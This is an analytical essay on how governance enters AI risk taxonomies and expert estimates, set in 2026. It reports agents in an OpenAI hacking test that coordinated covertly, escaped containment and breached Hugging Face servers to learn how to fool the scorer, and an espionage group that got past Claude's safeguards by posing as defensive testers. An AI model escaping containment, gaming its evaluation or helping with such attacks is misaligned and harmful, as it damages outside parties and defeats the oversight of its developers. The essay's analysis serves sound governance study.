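OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Most of the trouble came from a research model that it never intended to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. OpenAI says in its technical report that it disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents (copies of the models that carry out tasks with software tools) off the internet.

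The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

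The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received impossible problems and had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the automated scorer would check their methods. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

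The attack fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense of "accident" well, because the systems behaved in ways that nobody at OpenAI intended. The word is still slightly odd here, because METR found that many of the participating agents knew the attack was outside their task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* would call it misalignment, because the agents knowingly did something their developer did not want. Which label applies depends on the classification, not on the governance baseline.

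### Whether OpenAI was negligent

The case for negligence rests mostly on the timeline. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the company found that its agents had taken control of an internal service. It fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day.

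In its defence, OpenAI says the incident involved "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled agents. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. The people who handled the July outage apparently did not understand what the message board meant, even though colleagues had seen one in May. This can happen in a large organization without anyone behaving unreasonably.

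The claim that the combination was rare is not very convincing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, so tasks that seemed impossible were common. Agents in other experiments had already used strangers' Hugging Face credentials twice in May. The company's wording is also inconsistent. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which is much closer to the legal idea of negligence.

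OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack if it had taken more care. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run it on these tests. OpenAI now says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff let the test continue.

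Governance affects how firmly anyone can call this negligence. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, describes significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring but says that the standards the industry should adopt remain an open question. On 27 June, on-call staff traced the alarm to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. If a regulator had already required companies to stop a test whenever agents did this, OpenAI would clearly have broken the rule by letting the test continue. Without such a rule, a court would have to work out what a reasonable AI company does, with few companies to compare. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so some official judgement may follow.

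Better policing of individuals would have made little difference, since no person was plotting anything. An agreement between AI companies might have prevented the attack if it had required them to monitor tests like this one.

### Whether competition was to blame

OpenAI attributes the incident to flaws in training, safeguards that it had not extended to internal tests, and warnings that it failed to escalate. It does not name competition as a cause, but this is weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company facing a subpoena has little reason to disclose that it was rushing.

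METR could not settle the matter either. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work. But OpenAI set the scope, which largely excluded its decisions before and after the attack, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. After the Uber crash, reporters learned why the engineers had switched off the emergency brake, and a public agency examined Uber's safety culture. Nobody has published anything similar about deadlines, budgets or rejected safety proposals at OpenAI.

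Its rivals' experience offers some indirect evidence. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The article mentions no such case at Google. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the Anthropic breaches happened during misconfigured tests going back to April.

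Even if OpenAI had been perfectly careful, similar incidents would still have happened at other companies, so changing one company's behaviour would have left much of the risk in place. This may reflect a structural problem, but it would also be true if the companies had simply made the same mistake. All of them need to find out how well their models can hack, which means giving a capable model a hacking task and relying on the containment around it. If everyone underestimated how good the models had become at escaping containment, there would be a series of incidents even without any rivalry. The word "misconfigured" suggests this kind of error, though people also make more errors when they are short of time.

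Incidents at organizations that sell no models would help separate the two explanations. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has described other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular, as separate from this one. The institute is a government body with no products to rush to market, so if one of those incidents began in its own tests, commercial rivalry would be a poor explanation for it.

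On the present evidence, a shared testing fault explains the 2026 incidents at least as well as competition does, but that may not be true of the next incident. Before July, a company could plausibly say it had not known its test environments were so weak. Every developer has now been warned, and OpenAI has said publicly that fixing the problem is slow and expensive. A company that skips the work to keep up with its rivals would be in much the same position as Uber's engineers. Common testing rules would help whichever explanation is right, because they would spread what OpenAI learned and ensure that no company fell behind its rivals by acting on it.

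## Governance in current AI risk lists and expert estimates

A table with risks in rows and levels of governance in columns, as with the three cases above, can show how governance affects risk. Most published lists of AI risks have only the rows. They either leave governance in the background, as a condition that affects every risk, or include its failure as another row.

### Background condition or listed risk

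The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no heading for bad governance. It discusses what companies and governments do about the risks separately, under risk management. Malicious use and malfunctions are close to misuse and accidents. Systemic risks are broad effects on society, such as lost jobs, and only partly match structural risks, which depend on whether changing one agent would help. If a company released an unsafe system to beat a rival, the system would presumably go under malfunctions and the rivalry would go somewhere else.

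*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy based on accountability, came closer to including institutions. One of its types covers harms that nobody in particular is responsible for, but it has no type for failed regulation.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks and classifies them in two ways. One scheme covers causes, recording whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each.

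None of these questions is about institutions. A pathogen attack planned with a chatbot's help counts as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, whether or not there is a police force. The Hugging Face intrusion would mostly count as AI-caused and pre-deployment, because it mostly involved an unreleased research model. Its intent is harder to code, since the agents expected to break in and OpenAI did not expect them to. A containment law might have prevented the intrusion, but it would not have changed any of these answers.

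The other scheme sorts risks by their effects into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain is "Governance failure", defined as inadequate regulation and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development". It is an odd item in a list of effects because the only effects in its definition are ineffective governance and an "inability to manage AI risks appropriately", and those risks are mostly the other subdomains. "Competitive dynamics", listed next to it, is similar because it covers races between developers or states, which do harm by making unsafe releases more likely.

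Slattery and colleagues seem to have noticed part of the problem. They discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition of a risk, including one headed "Governance - Regulation" that did not explain how regulation was a risk. Regulation can do harm directly, and a law that forced hospitals to use a faulty diagnostic system, for example, would belong on a list of harms. But weak regulation mostly does harm by failing to stop something else.

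*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk and colleagues, lists 13 categories of risk separately from 50 sources of risk. One weakness can still appear on both lists, because governance is among the risks, while the sources include gaps in knowledge and difficulty in recognizing harm. A regulator that can't recognize a harm, for example, will probably fail to regulate it.

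### Counting one failure twice

Suppose an analyst assumes that there will be no competent AI regulator for the next five years. On that assumption, she estimates an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack and a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophic release of an unsafe system. For simplicity, she assumes that at most one of them will happen, so the total is 14 per cent. She also thinks that a competent regulator would halve each risk.

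If she now adds "governance failure" to her list, its probability is 7 per cent, made up of 4 points from attacks and 3 from releases. The rows then add up to 21 per cent, although she has not thought of any new way for a catastrophe to happen. The error gets worse when she estimates a regulator's effect. The attack and release rows fall by 7 points in total and the governance row falls by 7 as well, so she counts a reduction of 14 points. That equals the whole original risk, but half of that risk remains.

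Attributing 7 points to weak regulation and 8 to attackers is valid, but adding the shares is a mistake, as is comparing them as if fixing one cause would leave the other shares unchanged. In epidemiology, the shares of a disease due to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent, because someone who smoked and worked with asbestos may have needed both exposures to fall ill.

The analyst can avoid it by treating governance as a condition. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a competent regulator will exist in time, the total risk is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 14, or 11.9 per cent. Governance failure no longer has its own row, but the gap between 7 and 14 per cent shows how much it raises the risk.

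Keeping governance failure on the list can still be useful in practice, as long as nobody adds its probability to those of the other risks. Organizations usually assign an owner and a budget to each item in a risk register, but not to a background assumption. A ministry whose register listed cyberattacks and faulty models, but not its own shortage of inspectors, might never hire the inspectors it needs.

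### Sorting cases by the governance link that failed

Another solution is to give each case two labels, one for the harm and one for how governance failed. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe a system that supplies the second label. Their paper mainly tests how well language models predict the effects of policies. They present the system in an appendix as a forerunner of that work and don't claim most of the system's results as findings of the paper.

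They sorted 57 cases, 30 of them historical precedents from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear weapons, by seven mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How governance fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The decisive actor is outside the country that made the rule | Ships that sail under flags of convenience |
| Enforcement gap | People can see the violation, but nobody has the power to punish it | A duty to report AI incidents to an agency that cannot order a pause |
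| Capability leakage | Someone who holds a dangerous capability loses control of it | A.Q. Khan's network, which passed on centrifuge designs |
| Open-weight proliferation | A capability becomes public, and nobody can recall the copies | The Llama model weights, which people posted and mirrored online |
| Governance lag | The response exists but comes too late | The delay in declaring Ebola an international emergency |
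| Rivalry acceleration | Nobody can check whether rivals are holding back | A naval arms race |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and have no fallback | A blackout that spreads through a power grid |

The Repository always classifies the pathogen attack under weapons, but several of these labels could apply to it. If the attacker downloaded a model, it is a case of open-weight proliferation. If he used a foreign company outside his own country's jurisdiction, it is foreign free-riding. If his provider reported him to an agency that had no power to act, it is an enforcement gap.

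These labels are designed to depend on governance. Le and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring AI models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. If developers test each model only once, the rule can fail through governance lag, because users may later give the model tools that make it more dangerous. If developers run their own tests without audits, the weak point is verification. If the rule binds only domestic developers, the weak point is coverage.

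To find the weakest link, they score how well a measure closes off a mechanism by multiplying six factors:

C = r × a × v × e × t × h

The factors are relevance (r), coverage of the right actors (a), verification (v), enforcement (e), timeliness (t) and, where copying matters, containment (h). The factor whose repair would help most is the bottleneck. Suppose coverage is 0.2, enforcement is 0.5 and everything else is 1, which gives a score of 0.1. Perfect enforcement would raise the score only to 0.2, but perfect coverage would raise it to 0.5, so coverage is the bottleneck. Now suppose a treaty raises coverage to 0.9. The score becomes 0.45, and enforcement is the bottleneck, although the technology and the people using it are the same as before. (The score is useful only for comparing repairs, and Le and colleagues don't treat it as a probability.)

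They call their classification "orthogonal" to the Repository's domains, meaning that one kind of harm can arise through several mechanisms and one mechanism can lead to several kinds of harm. This is mostly right, except for the Repository's governance items, since "governance failure" is close to governance lag and "competitive dynamics" is close to rivalry acceleration. Moving those two items into the second label would remove most of the double counting.

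It is less clear that people can apply the second label reliably. When Le and colleagues let their classifier reject cases, it found one of the seven mechanisms in only 7 of 26 reports from an AI incident database. It rejected the other 19 as product harms, including a case of bias, a self-driving car crash, a wrongful arrest and an error by a welfare algorithm.

But they also looked at 11 failures that official inquiries had investigated, including an Australian welfare scheme called Robodebt and a Dutch algorithm for childcare benefits. In their reading, both inquiries blamed a failure of verification, since officials trusted automated results without an independent audit or appeal. A short incident report about either scheme might well have described only a faulty algorithm. The Uber crash also looked like a fault in the car until investigators examined the company and the state's oversight.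 Some of the 19 rejected incidents may be classed as product harms only because nobody has held an inquiry into them.

Even after an inquiry, people can disagree about which link failed. A language model given only neutral facts named the same link as the inquiry in 8 of the 11 cases. The researchers' labels matched the inquiry's finding in 4 of the 8 cases they had already coded. For Fukushima, they had recorded a lack of resilience, but they read the inquiry as stressing the industry's influence over the regulator. Both were presumably true, and a stronger regulator might have insisted on more resilience. Eleven cases are far too few to show how often such disagreements would arise.

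### How 272 experts made their estimates

Using governance baselines as columns requires estimates of the same risks under different baselines. Saeri and colleagues collected such estimates in a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Their list of risks was the Repository's 24 subdomains, which include governance failure and competitive dynamics.

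For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 155 for governance failure and 68 for competitive dynamics. Only 12 of the experts who named a type of employer worked in government.

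Each expert gave one answer assuming business as usual, with no further AI-specific mitigation, and one assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

Saeri and colleagues told the experts little more than that about the second scenario because they worried that details, such as spending as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured an American licensing law and another a treaty with China. A domestic ban and an international agreement could both count as pragmatic mitigation, but in the earlier example of a developer that fears a foreign rival, the ban raised the risk and the agreement nearly removed it.

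"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes. An outcome qualifies if it reaches the top level in any of the scale's ten areas of harm. The threshold for deaths is more than a million, and the threshold for financial loss is 100 billion dollars, or about a thousandth of the world's yearly GDP. The researchers raised the financial threshold from 10 billion dollars after a pilot test because some AI-related risks already seemed to do more damage than that each year. A cyberattack that cost 120 billion dollars and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much higher, at about 1.2 billion deaths.

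Some of the catastrophic outcomes are failures of governance, such as "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state". Bostrom's plan to have everybody wear cameras and microphones could well count as the latter. An expert who imagined governments preventing AI-enabled attacks this way might have lowered their estimate for attacks and raised their estimate for a surveillance state. Perhaps nobody had such an extreme policy in mind, but the example shows that better policing isn't necessarily an improvement on this scale.

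### What changed with the baseline

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12 per cent each), inequality and unemployment, and power centralization (11 per cent each). All 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more.

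The table gives the average estimates for six risks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where available. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
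| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5% and 10% | Roughly 30–65% |

The figures for governance failure are inferred. Saeri and colleagues give a single range of 14 to 17 per cent for governance failure and competitive dynamics, with competitive dynamics at the upper end. With mitigations, governance failure must be between 5 and 10 per cent, because every risk is at least 5 per cent and governance failure is not among the five above 10 per cent.

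Expected severity on the five-point scale fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, when the baseline included ordinary, affordable precautions. Statistical tests suggest that none of the falls was due to chance. Some fall was likely, since the same people answered both questions and few would expect sensible precautions to make matters worse. The experts thought these precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by more than 40 per cent, but would still leave it at about one in eight.

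The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop. Saeri and colleagues offer three reasons why some risks fell by more percentage points than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher. Comparing proportions roughly corrects for the third reason but cannot separate the other two, so the drop is not clear evidence that races respond especially well to governance. The panel's optimism is also a little hard to reconcile with the difficulty of international coordination, unless many of the experts imagined a treaty.

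The fall in the estimate for governance failure is the hardest to interpret. The experts estimated the harm from inadequate regulation, first assuming that governments add nothing and then assuming that they make reasonable efforts. The business-as-usual scenario therefore already includes much of the failure they were rating, and the second scenario removes part of it by assumption. The remaining estimate presumably reflects the chance that governments try and still fall short.

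### Why the percentages cannot be added up

The five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, competitive dynamics and false information. The panel estimates the chance of a catastrophe from each at 21.5, 21.0, 18.0, 16.6 and 12.8 per cent respectively. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would equal the sum, 89.9 per cent, only if no two could happen together. It would be about 63 per cent if they were independent, and 21.5 per cent if they overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe under the other four headings was also one from dangerous capabilities.

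The survey cannot show where in this range the answer lies. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the risks are probably correlated. The risks also probably overlap a lot. An AI-assisted bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race could lead a company to release the model used to make it. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that competition may tempt developers to press for weaker regulation, so developers and regulators could become less able to prevent harm at the same time. A single catastrophe might therefore fall under four of the 24 headings.

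The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report sharp differences over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. If three-quarters of a panel said 5 per cent and the rest said 71 per cent, the average would be 21.5 per cent, but hardly anyone on the panel would believe that figure. The fall from 18 risks to five also depends on how many averages are just above or below 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparison and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

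The absolute numbers may well be too high. The experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and people who are worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer. Estimates for 2030 from earlier forecasting tournaments were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they were for much larger disasters, with thresholds such as 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. A bias that affected both scenarios equally would distort the proportional falls less than the absolute numbers.

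### What fixed categories can hide

Saeri and colleagues fixed all 24 risk definitions in advance, so the experts could change their estimates between the two scenarios but not the list of risks. The researchers acknowledge that their taxonomy forced distinct labels on risks that overlap. Experts had no way to answer that a catastrophe would still happen under better governance but would belong in a different category, so the study provides no evidence about whether risks change category.

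Moving a risk to another category could look like a reduction in risk. Suppose an expert expects a company to release an unsafe system because it is racing a rival, and counts this under competitive dynamics. She then imagines that mitigations end the race, but thinks the company might still release the system out of carelessness. The remaining risk has little to do with competition, so she might move it to misalignment or lack of robustness. Her estimate for competitive dynamics would then fall by more than the actual danger did, and her estimate for misalignment would fall by less.

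The published averages are consistent with this: competitive dynamics fell by 58 per cent and misalignment by about 47 per cent. They are equally consistent with experts thinking races are easier to stop than misalignment is to fix. Different groups of experts rated the two risks, and the gap is small enough that it may not be meaningful.

A study of reclassification would have to keep the events fixed and let the headings vary. Researchers could write short descriptions of catastrophes, including who did what and why, and ask experts to categorize each one assuming several different levels of policing, regulation and international coordination. They could ask separately how likely each catastrophe was at each level. If experts moved the unsafe release from "competitive dynamics" to "misalignment" when a treaty was in force, but left the pathogen attack under "weapons" however good the police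 were, that would be direct evidence that only some categories depend on governance. The descriptions of governance would need to be much more specific than "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", because two experts who agreed about everything else could categorize the same case differently if one pictured a national regulator and the other a treaty.

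## What AI governance in 2026 can and cannot enforce

Anyone who has to act on a list of AI risks needs to know which assumed level of governance is closest to the real one. In Bostrom's default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing harm or settle dangerous disputes with one another. The optimistic reading of the accident and misuse categories assumes that institutions catch misuse and make companies follow safety rules. In late 2026, the ability to catch misuse is somewhere between these two levels. Most safety rules are too new to judge, and coordination between states is still close to Bostrom's description.

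### What AI companies catch

AI companies do much of the policing of AI misuse because they can see what their users ask for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which the company detected suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 that turned out to be espionage.

*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, identifies the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. They then tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work independently, and a few of the attempts succeeded.

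Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The company caught the misuse only after the attacks had begun, whereas Bostrom's standard is that the police can stop people beforehand. The ban did little to the attackers except cut them off from Claude, and Anthropic warned that attackers could use other capable models in the same way. If the attackers worked for the Chinese government, American police had little prospect of arresting them.

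Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all the accounts it banned in that period. Its latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

None of these figures gives an interception rate. If the 832 accounts were 90 per cent of those used for serious cyber misuse of Claude, about 90 escaped notice; if they were 10 per cent, about 7,500 did. Anthropic can't easily tell which is closer, because it sees only what it detects. The cases in its September 2026 report can't be used to estimate the rate either, since the company chose them for being notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

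The world is better governed when companies regularly find and ban attackers than when nobody is watching, but attacks are still far from "virtually impossible". Bostrom was also writing about what states can do, whereas Anthropic, a private company, mostly describes enforcing its own usage policy, and its main sanction is closing an account.

### What open models put out of reach

A developer's monitoring doesn't cover models that people have downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. An attacker can therefore avoid the leading companies' checks by using an open model roughly as capable as what those companies offered four months earlier. With the same lag, an open equivalent of the model that the espionage group used in September 2025 would have been available by about January 2026.

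The lag protects people better against some attacks than others. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, monitoring the closed models delays the danger by four months and achieves little afterwards. In cybersecurity, an attacker's chances depend partly on the defender's tools, so the lag can keep protecting defenders as long as they use models that are four months ahead of the attackers'.

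Four months is also only a rough guide to the lag, which may be longer or shorter in biology or hacking than in general capability. The largest open models need expensive computers, which many attackers would have to rent from a company that could, in principle, watch for misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish open models, so if the accusation is true, copying may be one reason the lag is so short.

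### Safety laws that have barely begun

The European Commission probably has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had already applied for a year. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. After only a few months, it is too early to know how readily the Commission will use these powers. They may also not cover some dangerous work, such as tests in California on a model the company never releases. The Hugging Face intrusion came mostly from a model of that kind.

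American rules are taking effect more slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, starts in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028. If open models stay four months behind closed ones, a closed model released in September 2026 will have an open equivalent by January 2027, about a year before the first of those audits.

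The White House has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report to note that voluntary frameworks differ in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and that there is little evidence of how well current safeguards work in practice.

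### What the readiness percentages count

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is a wider survey of government capacity. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led it, and its contributors include AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Its percentages for "governance readiness" are easy to misread.

The researchers looked for public evidence of specific facts about 24 countries, such as whether a regulator had investigated an AI product. They used these facts to rate each country on 22 indicators, placing it in one of five tiers on each. They described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements", and each percentage is the share of ratings in those two tiers. For example, the figure for institutions and organization is 51 per cent because about 49 of the 96 ratings (24 countries on four indicators) were in the top two tiers.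 This does not mean that half the countries have effective institutions or that institutions prevent half the harm.

The standard for a good rating can be low. On laws and policies, a country qualifies for the second tier if somebody has submitted an AI bill to its legislature and a regulator has held one meeting about a specific AI product. The method can also be too harsh, because the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence. A country that handles incident reports confidentially could appear to have no reporting system. The percentages also give Ethiopia the same weight as the United States, although American rules matter far more to OpenAI and Anthropic.

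Comparing indicators is more informative than reading any one figure alone, though the standard is not equally demanding for all of them.

| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Sharing risk information and running exercises across borders | 7 |
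| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Mitigating risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Governments seem to be much better at writing standards and joining international bodies than at controlling what companies deploy or finding out what has gone wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about weak regulators therefore still seems fair. Few governments can show evidence for the assumption that regulators can already make AI companies follow safety rules.

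### Companies that hold back on their own

Where no regulator can make a company stop, safety depends partly on whether the company will stop voluntarily. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company replaced that promise with a policy under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

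A reasonable argument for the new policy is that holding back can raise the overall risk if a rival is more reckless. But the policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on how fast other companies are moving, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by a structural cause. If every developer adopted the same rule and the race was close, none would pause, even if they all thought their safeguards were inadequate.

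Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed its restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

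These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always prevents restraint. However, they followed public embarrassments, and the August pauses were short and nearly simultaneous, so neither company can have fallen far behind the other. They also don't directly test Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic suspended only part of its work. A better test would be a company stopping for six months, because of a danger only it could see, while its rivals carried on. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as safe enough to start again.

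### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

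In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was due that month. It had not taken place by 17 November, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At that point, the September meeting was the latest exchange either government had confirmed.

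The channel will depend on regulation within each country, because a government can't warn the other about accidents that its own companies have kept quiet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

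Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as an attack. But a government that sponsored an attack has good reason to hide it, so a hotline probably wouldn't have exposed the 2025 espionage campaign.

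Exchanging test methods could also make each side less likely to overestimate how reckless the other is. But nothing the governments have announced limits what either side may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The talks have so far done little to move the world away from Bostrom's default condition.

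### The case that ordinary institutions can cope

Weak control over AI companies would matter less if the rest of society could absorb the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it can. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, which would give institutions time to adapt.

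On accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations try a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips would be withdrawn and fixed long before anyone let it run a factory. Most high-risk industries already have strict regulations that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Market pressure also helps when people can see whose product failed, as they can after a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market pressure and regulation worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

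They also doubt that countries will race to neglect safety, because a country that adopts AI carelessly mostly suffers the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but did not race in the same way to build power stations.

On misuse, they note that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be marketing or phishing, and only the sender knows which. They conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model, where an attacker would do damage. Email filters and secure browsers work against phishing, and suppliers of biological materials can screen their customers. These defences work equally well whether the attacker used Claude, an open model or no AI at all, so they are a good answer to the four-month lag.

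Restricting access to models, by contrast, relies on a single barrier. In a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions keep dangerous capabilities scarce for a few months at most, and that doing so for longer would require ever more intrusive controls on what people may build and publish. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

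Their best historical example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone could download them, including criminals. But defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to find and fix flaws. Even so, in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

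Resilience also reduces the amount of policing needed. If faster vaccines and better protective equipment cut the deaths from each attack from 10 million to 1 million, the police in the earlier example would have to stop just over 85 per cent of attackers, instead of 98.5 per cent, to stay below Bostrom's threshold. Enough protection might remove the vulnerability altogether, so that nobody would need to wear a camera.

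The two approaches recommend very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic processes. Universal surveillance would do the first two. But Narayanan and Kapoor share Bostrom's worry about measures adopted in a panic, and warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later be forced into more onerous and less effective policies.

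### How well the case holds up

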